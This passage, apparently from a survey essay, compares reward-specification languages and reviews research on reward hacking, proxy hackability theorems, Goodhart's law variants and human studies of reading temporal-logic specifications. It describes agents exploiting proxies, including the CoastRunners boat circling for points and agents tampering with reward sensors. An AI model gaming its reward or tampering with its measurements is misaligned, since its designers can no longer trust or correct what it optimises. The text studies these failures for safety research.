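The trouble comes from averaging. The gain from the four robots in five that patrol 50% faster outweighs the loss of the fifth, which never patrols again. Discounting makes the agent impatient, but reducing it hardly helps. At a discount factor of 0.999, the repair still scores higher, by about 66 to 55. As the factor approaches 1, the break-even risk falls only to one in three, because the robot completes three short rounds in the time of two long ones.

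As a remedy, Hahn and colleagues propose their combined language, which puts a logical condition ahead of the discounted reward. They mark a state of the machine that the patrol keeps returning to, and the condition is to maximise the probability of visiting that state infinitely often.

| Policy | Chance of patrolling forever | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Detour on every round | 1 | 5.0 |
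| Repair at once | 0.8 | 6.2 |

The plain reward machine ranks the policies by the right-hand column. Once the condition takes priority, the ranking depends on the left-hand column, and the detour ranks first however long it is. When Hahn and colleagues trained an agent on the combined objective, it learned to patrol and keep away from the wire.

A reward machine could also have produced the same patrol. If the designer adds an event for "robot disabled" with a penalty of 7 points, the repair's return drops to about 4.8 and the detour becomes optimal. But the right penalty depends on the risk. If the chance of damage were one in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed 268 points, and the minimum grows without limit as the chance shrinks. The designer has to know the risk in advance or pick a very large penalty and hope it is enough, whereas the long-run condition doesn't require choosing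 a penalty.

The reward machine cannot express the full ranking of policies. A robot that attempts the repair with probability one in a thousand on each round will eventually try, so its chance of patrolling forever is 0.8, the same as for a robot that tries at once. It gets the benefit later, though, so the combined objective ranks it below the robot that tries at once, which ranks below one that never tries. This order holds for any nonzero probability below one. But a reward machine's score changes smoothly with the policy, so as the probability shrinks toward zero, the robot's score approaches the score for never trying, and the score for trying at once cannot stay between them.

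Few designers would insist on that ranking. It rates a robot that almost never takes the risk below one that takes it immediately. It also lets the smallest avoidable chance of failure outweigh any gain in speed, which violates the continuity axiom. The part of the objective that a reward machine cannot express is also the hardest part to defend. The combined language can also specify objectives that have no best policy. Hahn and colleagues note this for an agent that earns a point for one action and nothing for another, but must take the unrewarded action infinitely often. The agent always gains by putting that action off a little longer.

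### When a coarse proxy becomes exploitable

A cruder objective is not always dangerous. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show how small the difference between a harmless one and a dangerous one can be, using the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The robot's score is the total value of the rooms it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Comparison that the proxy gets backwards |
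|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic against bedroom and kitchen: proxy 1 to 0, truth 1 to 2 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom against kitchen: proxy 2 to 1, truth 2.5 to 3 |

In this setting a proxy is hackable exactly when there are two sets of rooms, $A$ and $B$, with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(A) > J_{\text{proxy}}(B) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(A) < J_{\text{true}}(B).$$

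Both inequalities are strict, so ties are harmless. The proxy that ignores only the kitchen is safe because it never ranks a truly worse set of rooms higher, though it sometimes ranks one set above another when their true values are equal. The proxy that counts rooms is safe in the third row because the most valuable room, at 2, is worth less than the two least valuable together, at 2.5. A kitchen worth 3 would make that proxy unsafe, because it would be worth more than those two rooms combined.

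Skalse and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that a proxy can safely omit things that together matter less than any one thing it keeps. The exact condition is stricter, because the combined value of the omissions must not exceed the smallest difference between any two different proxy totals. Let the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen be 1, 1.5 and 0.6, and let the proxy ignore the kitchen. The kitchen matters less than either other room, but its value exceeds the 0.5 difference between them. The proxy therefore ranks the bedroom alone (1.5) above the attic and kitchen together (1), although their true values are 1.5 and 1.6.

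Even a hackable proxy may do no damage. In the example, the robot can clean all three rooms, which earns the top score under every proxy in the table. The flaw appears when the robot has to choose, for instance because its battery lasts long enough to clean either the kitchen or the other two rooms. A robot rewarded for the number of rooms it cleans will then leave the kitchen dirty. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking, even though almost any proxy is hackable over all stochastic policies under their general theorem.

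The main objection to the whole case is that a designer could also write 1, 0, 0 in an unrestricted language. The restricted language allows 1, 1, 1, so it did not force the designer to leave out the bedroom and kitchen. The designer either forgot them or thought they would take care of themselves, and a richer language would not have prevented either mistake. In terms of the two distances, the language gap is zero and the flaw is designer's error.

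The example is evidence against restriction only if the language itself forces the designer to use the coarse proxy. If designers could reward the number of clean rooms but could not weight rooms differently, weights of 1, 1, 1 would be the best available proxy for 1, 1.5, 3, and even a careful designer could not avoid the flaw.

Languages built on named events do something similar to any continuous quantity. Skalse and colleagues compare a bell-shaped true reward with a step function that looks like a simpler version of it. Suppose three neighbouring positions are truly worth 0.4, 0.5 and 1, and the only event available is "good position", which gives 1 point for any position worth at least 0.5. An agent in the middle can stay there, or move left or right with equal probability. Staying is truly worth 0.5 but scores 1 under the step function, while moving is worth 0.7 on average but scores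 only 0.5. The step function therefore favours the worse choice, even though it never ranks a worse position above a better one.

Adding more events would make the steps smaller but wouldn't remove them. A Python function or a full reward machine can return the measured quantity, but a simple reward machine can't because its rewards are fixed. This gap is probably the most likely of those described so far to trouble an ordinary designer, since distance, speed and energy use are all continuous.

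### Omissions under pressure

In the cleaning example, the omission did harm because the rooms competed for limited battery power. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analysed this kind of competition in general. According to Skalse and colleagues' summary of the result, optimising a proxy that depends on only some of the features that matter to the true reward can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. The result assumes that the environment has *decreasing marginal utility*, where each further unit of a good thing adds less value than the one before, and *increasing opportunity cost*, where each further unit of one thing requires giving up more of the others.

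In an invented example, a robot divides its effort between tidiness, $x$, and care for the furniture, $y$, with $x^2 + y^2 = 1$. The true reward is $\ln x + \ln y$, and the proxy is $\ln x$ alone.

| $x$ | $y$ | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.35 | −0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | −0.01 | −1.97 |
| 0.9999 | 0.014 | −0.0001 | −4.26 |

Between the last two rows, the proxy improves by about 0.01 and the true reward falls by 2.29. The robot gives up most of the remaining care for a negligible gain in tidiness because the proxy omits care. As $x$ approaches 1, the true reward falls without bound. A robot that stopped at a moderate level of tidiness would do little harm, so the loss depends on how hard the agent optimises as well as on the omission.

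The theorem applies regardless of why a feature is missing, so the loss is the same whether the language had no term for furniture or the designer never thought about furniture. The result shows that omissions can cause large losses, but it counts against restriction only to the extent that restriction causes more omissions.

Pan and colleagues (2022) wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments and found that optimising them led to hacking in five of nine settings. In some cases, the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept climbing, so a crude proxy can pass an early trial. But the researchers chose the flaws themselves, so five in nine is not the rate at which designers choose flawed rewards. They also did not compare one reward language with another.

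### "Could not say" and "did not think to say"

Sorting the cases by cause leaves a shorter list of real language gaps than the theorems might suggest.

| Objective | Language that cannot state it | Language that can |
|---|---|---|
| Choose differently in the two rooms | Markov reward | Reward machine |
| Fetch both items, preferably the mail first | A single temporal-logic formula | Reward machine |
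| Let any avoidable risk to the patrol outweigh any gain in speed | Reward machine | Reward machine with a long-run condition |
| Pay in proportion to a continuous measurement | Simple reward machine | General-purpose program |
| Follow a route in at least half of all runs, with no credit for more | Any score for single runs | A threshold applied to the average |

The cleaning robot is left out here because an ordinary Markov reward function can state all of its true values. The boat race in its simplest form is also left out, because a larger reward for finishing would have been enough. The repair that Hahn and colleagues prefer does need their combined language, but the original failure came from an assumption the designer did not think to state. The flipped Lego block is left out too, because its missing conditions were easy to write.

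These famous failures, however, are weak evidence in either direction. Their designers did not have to express the objective in a temporal logic or as a small state machine, so a restriction could hardly have caused the failures. Failures that restriction does cause would occur among designers who work in restricted languages, and a list drawn mostly from video games and simulated robots would not include them.

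Some flaws fall between the two causes. Hahn and colleagues observe that a constraint can be easy to state by itself but hard to build into a reward signal. A reward machine can include the patrol penalty, for example, but the designer must first work out how large to make it for a risk that may be unknown. A designer who has thought of the danger and has a language that can express the penalty may still leave it out because getting it right takes too much work.

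## The case that the choice of language makes no difference

The arguments for and against restriction both depend on the reward language affecting how often, or how badly, agents exploit a proxy. A third view is that the language hardly matters, because every proxy differs from the true reward somewhere and training will lead agents to exploit the difference. This argument is also a reconstruction, because the research behind it concerns imperfect proxies in general and does not compare reward languages.

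The weak version of this claim is that reward hacking remains possible whatever language the designer uses. The strong version adds that hacking is equally frequent and equally harmful in every language.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The argument usually starts from Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in a 1975 article on monetary policy, where he wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind such collapses. For the law to support the claim that the choice of reward language makes no difference, changing the language must affect none of the four.

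*Regressional* Goodhart happens because anyone who selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Suppose a proxy equals the true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward and the error follow bell curves of the same width. A behaviour that scores 10 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only 5 points above average on the true reward. The language can change the size of the error. For instance, rounding a continuous measurement to a few fixed rewards adds to it.

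El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that over-optimising a measure can be merely useless for the goal or can harm it, depending on how likely very large discrepancies between the two are. A simple reward machine gives rewards from a fixed list, so it cannot give an absurdly large one when a sensor fails, whereas a program can return any number. But capping each reward does not guarantee safety, since the boat in the lagoon collected only ordinary ten-point targets.

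In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes behaviour into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Points and progress may well go together among people who play CoastRunners normally, but in the lagoon a boat can collect points without making progress. *Embedded Agency* notes that the change is sharp, which makes extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart. The language clearly can matter here, because once a run has satisfied "eventually finish", the agent gains nothing by doing more, while a running total of points always rewards scoring more.

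*Causal* Goodhart arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but the proxy doesn't cause the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a learned reward that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length gives longer answers that are no better. The mistake is in what a person assumed, or a model learned, about cause and effect, and changing the notation won't correct it. A language could still cause the problem if it had a term for length but none for informativeness.

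*Adversarial* Goodhart requires an agent that has its own goals and interferes with the proxy. *Scaling Laws* did not expect to see this in its experiments because it considered its 2022 models too weak to attempt it. If a reward function relies on a sensor, an agent that tampers with the sensor collects the reward, whatever language the function is written in. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function could in principle forbid tampering whose effects show up in the environment's state, but the language would need a way to refer to those effects.

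So a change of language could affect all four mechanisms to some extent, though it would help least with the causal and adversarial ones. A theorem that Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 is a better argument for the invariance view.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The theorem concerns pairs of reward functions for which no change of policy raises one score and lowers the other. If the agent may use any stochastic policy, either one of the two functions is *trivial*, giving every policy the same score, or both rank all policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case, but the case of identical rankings matters a good deal for reward languages.

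The proof uses *visit counts*. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the visit count is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted:

$$F^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)\Big],\qquad J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

In the second equation, a policy's score is just the reward for each action multiplied by how often the policy takes it, added up over all actions. The score is therefore *linear* in these visit counts, so a given change in the counts changes the score by the same amount whatever the counts were before.

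Take an invented workshop robot that can sort parts, sweep the floor or wait at each step. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, its visit counts always add up to 100. The designer values sorting and sweeping at 1 each and waiting at 0, so the true reward is (1, 1, 0). The proxy pays only for sorting, (1, 0, 0). Now change the visit counts by (1, −2, 1):

| | Sorting | Sweeping | Waiting | Proxy score | True score |
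|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| After | 31 | 58 | 11 | 31 | 89 |

The proxy rises by 1 and the true reward falls by 1, a change that can be split into two steps. Swapping one visit of sweeping for one of sorting raises the proxy from 30 to 31 and leaves the true reward at 90. This allows the robot to swap another visit of sweeping for waiting, which lowers the true reward to 89 and leaves the proxy at 31.

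The same trick works in general. Suppose policies $A$ and $B$ tie under the true reward, but the proxy prefers $A$. An agent could toss a heavily weighted coin at the start of each run, usually following $A$ but occasionally following a policy that is worse under the true reward. If the worse policy is rare enough, this mixture still scores higher than $B$ on the proxy but scores lower on the true reward. If no policy is worse than $A$ under the true reward, mixing a little of a better policy into $B$ produces the same kind of disagreement. The same argument applies to policies that tie under the proxy but not under the true reward. Two reward functions that never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders must therefore have the same ties, and so the same ranking.

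Skalse and colleagues needed a longer argument for policies that cannot remember a coin toss. In a hallway, an agent following an even mixture of "always go left" and "always go right" tosses a coin once and keeps to that direction. An agent that chooses afresh at every step goes back and forth instead. The proof therefore looks at policies that give every action a positive probability. Starting from any such policy, a nearby policy can produce any small change in visit counts that the environment permits, so the agent can make the tilt. By linearity, the result then extends from that neighbourhood to all policies.

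The theorem still applies if the agent is limited to good policies (those within a fixed margin of the best proxy score) or to nearly deterministic ones (those that, in each state, take one action at least 99 percent of the time), because these sets contain such neighbourhoods too.

The coin-toss argument barely depends on the notation. It requires only that the score of a mixture equal the weighted average of the scores of its parts. This holds for a reward machine, for a Python program that reads the whole run, and for the probability that a temporal-logic formula is true, so switching between these languages does not avoid the argument.

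A more unusual language can express a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Suppose the true reward is the share of runs in which a robot follows a certain route, and the proxy is the same share capped at 50 percent. The proxy gives the same score to policies that follow the route in 60 and 80 percent of runs, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, so it is safe over all stochastic policies. The theorem doesn't cover this proxy because capping an average breaks linearity. An even mixture of a policy that never follows the route and one that always does scores 50 percent, while the two policies' own scores average 25 percent. This is one of the objectives that can't be expressed by scoring single runs, so even the weak version of invariance holds only for languages whose scores average over runs.

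*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the invariance view some further support by extending the theorem to agents that learn in a simulation or plan with a learned model of the world. If the model ranks policies at all, and ranks them differently from reality, then among all stochastic policies there is some change of policy that improves the score in the model and worsens it in reality. This holds even if the reward function is perfect.

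Skalse and colleagues draw a conclusion close to the weak version. A reward function for a narrow task and one for the designer's broader values rank policies differently, so the pair is hackable. A designer who rewards only the task therefore risks behaviour that conflicts with those values. The researchers suggest that reward functions must encode broad human values or risk hacking, though they caution against strong conclusions.

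### What the theorem leaves open

The choice of language matters because of the theorem's exception for identical rankings. If a language can express a reward function equivalent to the true reward, a designer can avoid hackability by writing that function. If it can't, every non-trivial proxy in the language is hackable, however careful the designer. A restriction can therefore make a hackable proxy certain when it would otherwise have been only likely. The practical difference may be small, since few designers of complex tasks will match the true reward exactly in any language.

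The theorem also proves only that a bad change exists, and that change need not do any harm, as with the cleaning robot. The workshop robot's best policy under its proxy is to sort all the time. That policy earns the highest possible true score, and the most direct route to it never lowers the true score.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy and true reward as hackable even if they disagree only about some elaborate behaviour with a low proxy score and a very high true reward. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so missing that opportunity hardly counts as a failure of the dishwashing reward. They worry more about simple behaviours of this kind, because an agent could find them early in training, which would lead people to trust the proxy, and then abandon them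 as it optimised further.

The theorem also doesn't measure how bad the change is. *Imperfect World Models* offers a relaxed definition for its own setting, which counts a disagreement about which of two policies is better only if the gap in score exceeds some amount $\varepsilon$ on both sides. The same approach works for reward functions. Suppose the true reward is a continuous measurement between 0 and 1, and a simple reward machine rounds it to the nearest of ten evenly spaced levels. Each reward is then off by at most 0.05, so with $\gamma$ at 0.99 no policy's score is off by more than 5 points out of 100. When the agent changes policy, the gain in proxy score and the loss in true score together cannot exceed 10. A machine with a hundred levels is also hackable, but it lowers that limit to 1.

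This calculation relies on the proxy being close to the true reward in every state. That is true when the proxy only rounds the true reward, but usually not when it omits something. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

### Short lists of policies

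Safe proxies are easier to find when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. The second theorem of Skalse and colleagues originally stated that if at least two policies on such a list have different visit counts, then any true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is safe but ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models* corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the visit counts do not all lie on a single line.

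To see why, suppose the workshop robot can always sort, always sweep or divide its time equally between the two. The visit counts are (100, 0, 0), (0, 100, 0) and (50, 50, 0), so the third option lies halfway between the other two. Along this line, the total reward from any reward function must rise, fall or stay flat. If the true reward is non-trivial, a proxy therefore ranks the three options in the same order, in the reverse order or all equally. None of these is the kind of safe proxy that the theorem guaranteed.

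If always waiting replaces the mixed policy, the policies no longer lie on a line, and the proxy (1, 0, 0) is safe for the true reward (1, 1, 0). The proxy ties sweeping with waiting, which the designer would not, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. The proof finds such proxies by gradually turning the true reward into its negative. A preference must become a tie before it can reverse, so the reward function at the first tie is safe. When the policies lie on a line, all the preferences become ties at once, which leaves a trivial reward function.

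A reward function can sometimes be simplified safely in only a very few ways. Skalse and colleagues studied an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. A reward function could make some pairs of policies equal in value, but any that made three equal made all four equal.

This result could help a designer who lets an agent pick from a few preset controllers, provided the reward language can express one of the safe proxies. Most training methods adjust probabilities gradually instead of choosing from a short list. A finite list that covers nearly all of the space of policies helps little, because its safe proxies can differ only slightly from the true reward.

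### The angle between proxy and true reward

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study when optimising a proxy begins to do harm. They treat each reward function as an arrow in the space of visit counts and measure the angle, from 0° to 180°, between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's. This angle is one of the STARC distances, so it ignores differences that cannot affect how policies rank.

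The achievable visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and deterministic policies sit at its corners. Training roughly follows the steepest uphill route on the proxy. Inside the solid, this route runs straight in the proxy's direction, so the true reward also rises as long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°. Eventually the route hits a face, because no action can have a negative visit count, and turns to follow that face. The true reward can start to fall at such a turn only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the direction pointing straight out of the face.

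For the workshop robot, the solid is a triangle. Suppose sweeping is now worth 2, sorting 1 and waiting 0, and the robot starts by choosing at random, which gives a true score of 100. The route first reaches the edge where the robot no longer waits.

| Proxy (sorting, sweeping, waiting) | Angle to true reward | True score at the edge | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 0° | 167 | 200 |
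| 1, 1, 0 | 30° | 150 | 150 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 60° | 133 | 100 |

With the proxy (2, 1, 0), the robot first replaces waiting with sorting, which raises the true score. Once it has no waiting left to replace, it gives up sweeping for sorting, and the true score falls back to where it began. With (1, 1, 0), the robot stops changing its behaviour once no waiting is left, because every mix of sorting and sweeping earns the same proxy reward.

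A restricted language might force the designer to use the proxy in the middle row. If the only event is "working", the reward cannot distinguish sorting from sweeping, and the robot ends at 150. A language with separate events lets the designer write the perfect proxy, but also lets the designer swap the two values by mistake. A designer who chooses correctly with probability $p$, and otherwise swaps the values, averages $200p + 100(1-p)$. The richer language is therefore better when $p$ is above one half and worse when it is below. Both imperfect proxies are hackable, so the theorem does not separate them, although the designer loses 50 points with one and 100 with the other.

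Karwowski and colleagues tested the geometry on small grids, cliffs, trees and randomly generated environments. In each, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, blended them into ten proxies at different distances from the true reward, and optimised the proxies with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. They attribute the remaining variation partly to distance, since the drop is less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small. Nobody designed these proxies, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often human designers would see a drop. It also excludes proxies that are bad from the start.

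They also derived a rule for stopping training in time. The designer sets an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle, and training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance through the space of visit counts drops below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's arrow. Under (2, 1, 0), the robot's rate of gain equals the arrow's length until it reaches the edge and half that length afterwards. With $\theta$ at 60°, the threshold is 0.87 times the arrow's length, so training stops at the edge with a true score of 133. A designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 20° would set the threshold at 0.34 times the length, and training would continue until the true score fell to 100.

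In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but stopping early lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the true reward, depending on the environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the angle was small. A language that reliably keeps designers close to the true reward would therefore let them train for longer, while a wide language gap would force them to stop sooner or risk a drop.

### Correlation with ordinary behaviour

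Laidlaw and colleagues reject the strict definition of a safe proxy because hardly any real proxy could meet it. They argue that designers picture typical behaviour and choose a reward that works well for it. In a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated among ordinary human drivers.

Their definition starts from a *base policy* that represents this typical behaviour. A proxy is *$r$-correlated* if it has a correlation of $r > 0$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. The definition thus excludes proxies that were never reasonable and sets a threshold for how bad the result has to be.

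This threshold can change whether a case counts as reward hacking. If random choice is the workshop robot's base policy, optimizing the proxy (2, 1, 0) raises the true score from 100 to 133, then lowers it back to 100. Karwowski and colleagues would record a drop of 33 points, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it reward hacking, because the robot ends no worse than it began. If the true reward for sorting were 0.9 instead of 1, the robot would end at 90, below the base policy's 97, and the case would count.

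A short calculation shows why the correlation matters. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The true reward then equals $r$ times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. As the agent moves away from the base policy, the remainder can turn against the designer, but only as far as the agent's behaviour has changed:

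$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\; r\cdot\text{proxy gain}\;-\;\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}.$$

Here the gains are averages per step, and $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, measures how differently the new policy and the base policy distribute their visits. For the workshop robot, $r$ is the cosine of the angle, which is 0.87 for the proxy that rewards all work equally and 0.5 for the one with swapped values. For the same gain on the proxy, the guarantee holds for values of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ up to three times as large under the first proxy as under the second.

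Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind and use it to recommend a penalty on $\chi^2$ during training. The more strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward, the weaker the recommended penalty, which leaves the agent more freedom to improve. They tested the penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language models trained from human feedback. In all four, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising it without a penalty lowered the true reward below the base policy's. With the penalty, the agents improved on the base policy.

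So the language affects the guarantee through the correlations it lets designers reach. But a correlation reflects only what the base policy does. If human players almost never circle in the lagoon, the CoastRunners score could correlate strongly with progress, and optimizing it could still lead the boat to circle there. A change of language might raise the correlation without preventing the circling, or prevent the circling while lowering the correlation.

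### Which version survives

The weak version holds under certain conditions. Hacking is possible in any language that scores policies by averaging over runs, if the agent can choose any stochastic policy and the proxy does not rank policies exactly as the true reward does. Most ambitious tasks meet these conditions. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking in practice requires limiting either the policies available to the agent or how hard it optimises. A designer would need such limits whether the reward was written in Python or temporal logic.

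The strong claim that the choice of language never makes a difference does not follow from any of these results, and it is false as a general claim. With the same environment and training, the workshop robot ends at 150 in the narrow language and at 100 or 200 in the wider one. The wider language also averages 150 only if the designer is right exactly half the time. The mathematics does not determine the direction of the difference, which depends on both the language gap and the designer's error.

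Instead of relying on the theorems, a defender of the strong version could argue from psychology that misconceptions form before anyone starts to write. A designer who never thought about the furniture would then leave it out of a program, a reward machine and a formula alike. For omissions, this argument is more plausible than the mathematical one, but it does not cover losses from rounding or from missing events. It holds only if neither writing an objective in a strict notation nor reading it back makes people notice what they forgot, and only experiments with people can test that.

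## Can people spot a wrong objective by reading it?

Even without automatic checks, a restricted language could prevent misconceived objectives if people could read a short formal specification and notice that its objective is wrong. Researchers in formal methods (the mathematical specification and verification of systems) often claim that people can do this. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) collected 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this kind of claim about temporal logic. Three of the 25 cited social science in support, but none had people other than its own authors interpret the specifications.

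### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then tested the claim on 62 adults, some of them public volunteers and others from formal methods research groups. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, which extends linear temporal logic with time limits and numerical measurements. For example, a formula can require a robot to come within one metre of a flag during the first twenty seconds.

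Each specification limited the plans open to the blue team in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Blue won by reaching the flag and bringing it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. A case showed a starting position and a specification, and the participant chose one of three answers:

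- every plan that meets the specification wins;
- no plan can meet the specification;
- some plans that meet the specification allow blue to lose.

The third answer describes something close to a misconceived objective. Under the invented specification "blue eventually reaches the flag and is eventually at home", an agent that starts at home meets the second condition immediately. It can then satisfy the whole formula by walking to the flag and staying there, without winning the game.

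On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score about 33 percent. But half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who approved every one without reading would have scored about 50 percent. That comparison is slightly unfair to participants, because someone who rejected a bad specification for the wrong reason presumably got no credit.

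Participants erred heavily towards approval. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true, by a wider margin, for specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people approved a specification once they had found one winning plan. This cannot reveal the flaw in the flag example, because many plans that satisfy the formula do win. A reader has to look for a plan that satisfies the formula but loses, which an agent in training may find by trial and error.

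Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they were right. They were slightly surer of their correct answers than of their wrong ones, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Familiarity with formal methods correlated modestly with higher scores (0.28), but the 13 participants who rated themselves familiar were very confident whether they were right or wrong. A team that asks an expert to approve a specification therefore learns little from the expert's confidence.

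Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Most preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols probably weren't the main difficulty. Complexity had no significant effect either, although the specifications ranged from 17 to 49 symbols. These results don't rule out smaller effects. Participants made slightly more errors on longer specifications, and Siu and colleagues think stronger factors may have hidden an effect of complexity.

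They also decline to apply the 45 percent figure to people who check real robots. All the participants were new to the task, and even formal methods experts rarely validate specifications by hand. But the task was easier than a reward designer's in one respect, because participants knew from the game's rules exactly what counted as winning. A designer may not have worked out what the agent should do in every situation.

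### Misunderstood operators

People sometimes fail to spot a bad specification because they misread the notation. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying this after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker explained linear temporal logic incorrectly. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed the mistake.

Their study ran for two years in four rounds. The first three were written surveys of 90 students, 57 students and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. In the fourth, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud. The first round mainly collected likely errors, and the later rounds tested whether other people made them too.

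People often misread "until". The formula "$x$ until $y$" requires $y$ to happen eventually, but half of the students in the second round and nine of the 11 in the fourth thought it allowed $y$ never to happen. Some people also assumed that $x$ must stop being true once $y$ becomes true, which the formula doesn't require.

The most common mistake when writing formulas was to leave out "always" ($\Box$). In linear temporal logic, a condition without a temporal operator applies only to the first moment. Suppose a designer wants a robot never to enter the water and writes $\neg\text{water}$ instead of $\Box\neg\text{water}$. The robot satisfies the formula by starting on dry land, even if it enters the water later.

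"Eventually" misled experts as well as students. Asked to express that a red light is on at exactly one moment, some participants wrote

```
eventually(Red and after(always(not Red)))
```

where `after` means "from the next moment". They apparently expected "eventually" to pick out the first time the light comes on. But a light that flashes five times and then stays off also satisfies the formula, because the last flash meets the condition. Two formal methods researchers and 15 students made this error, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

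People made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them. The same was true in a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. That study collected over 3,000 responses and also covered a version of the logic for runs that end. In the table, "reading" means describing a formula in English, and "writing" means turning an English sentence into a formula.

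| Study | Group | Wrong answers, reading | Wrong answers, writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 57 logic students | 23% | 47% |
| First study | 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| First study | 11 logic students | 24% | 47% |
| Later study | 22 students on a course about autonomous agents | 16% | 21% |
| Later study | 18 students on the same course a year later | 16% | 25% |
| Later study | 24 attendees of a temporal-logic symposium and their colleagues | 20% | 34% |
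| Later study | 31 embedded-systems students, before a lecture on the logic | 48% | 66% |
| Later study | 24 students on the same embedded-systems course, after the lecture | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so the rows are not directly comparable. The reading and writing questions also did not all match, so some of the gap may come from harder writing questions. Still, all eight groups did worse on writing than on reading, including the symposium attendees, many of whom were specialists.

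Most of these errors would produce implementation bugs, so the short formulas of a restricted language can introduce bugs that an ordinary program might avoid. The same misunderstandings also make misconceived objectives harder to spot, because a reviewer who misreads a formula is judging a different objective from the one it expresses.

Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from the first study, in which people decided whether a given run satisfied a formula. Those participants knew the logic and did much better than the ones who played capture the flag, perhaps partly because they chose between two answers instead of three. They were right more often than wrong in all cases but one, where the difference was not significant. That case involved runs that violated the formula, which fits the same tendency to approve.

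Small changes to a notation may reduce errors without changing what it can express. Students using Electrum, a modelling tool whose logical operators are English words, sometimes put `after` between two conditions, as in ordinary English. The tool accepted these formulas but gave them a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator `next_state` in the following year's course and found evidence that this helped. The board of Alloy, a related modelling language, agreed to change the language so that such formulas produce an error.

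Training is another possible remedy. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated tutor that draws on this research and adapts to each learner's strengths and weaknesses. It teaches what the operators mean, so it should help most with misreadings, but someone can understand every operator in the flag example and still fail to think of the agent that stays at the flag.

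### Experts with four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, to design a reward function. The function consisted of only four numbers, so misunderstood operators can't explain the results.

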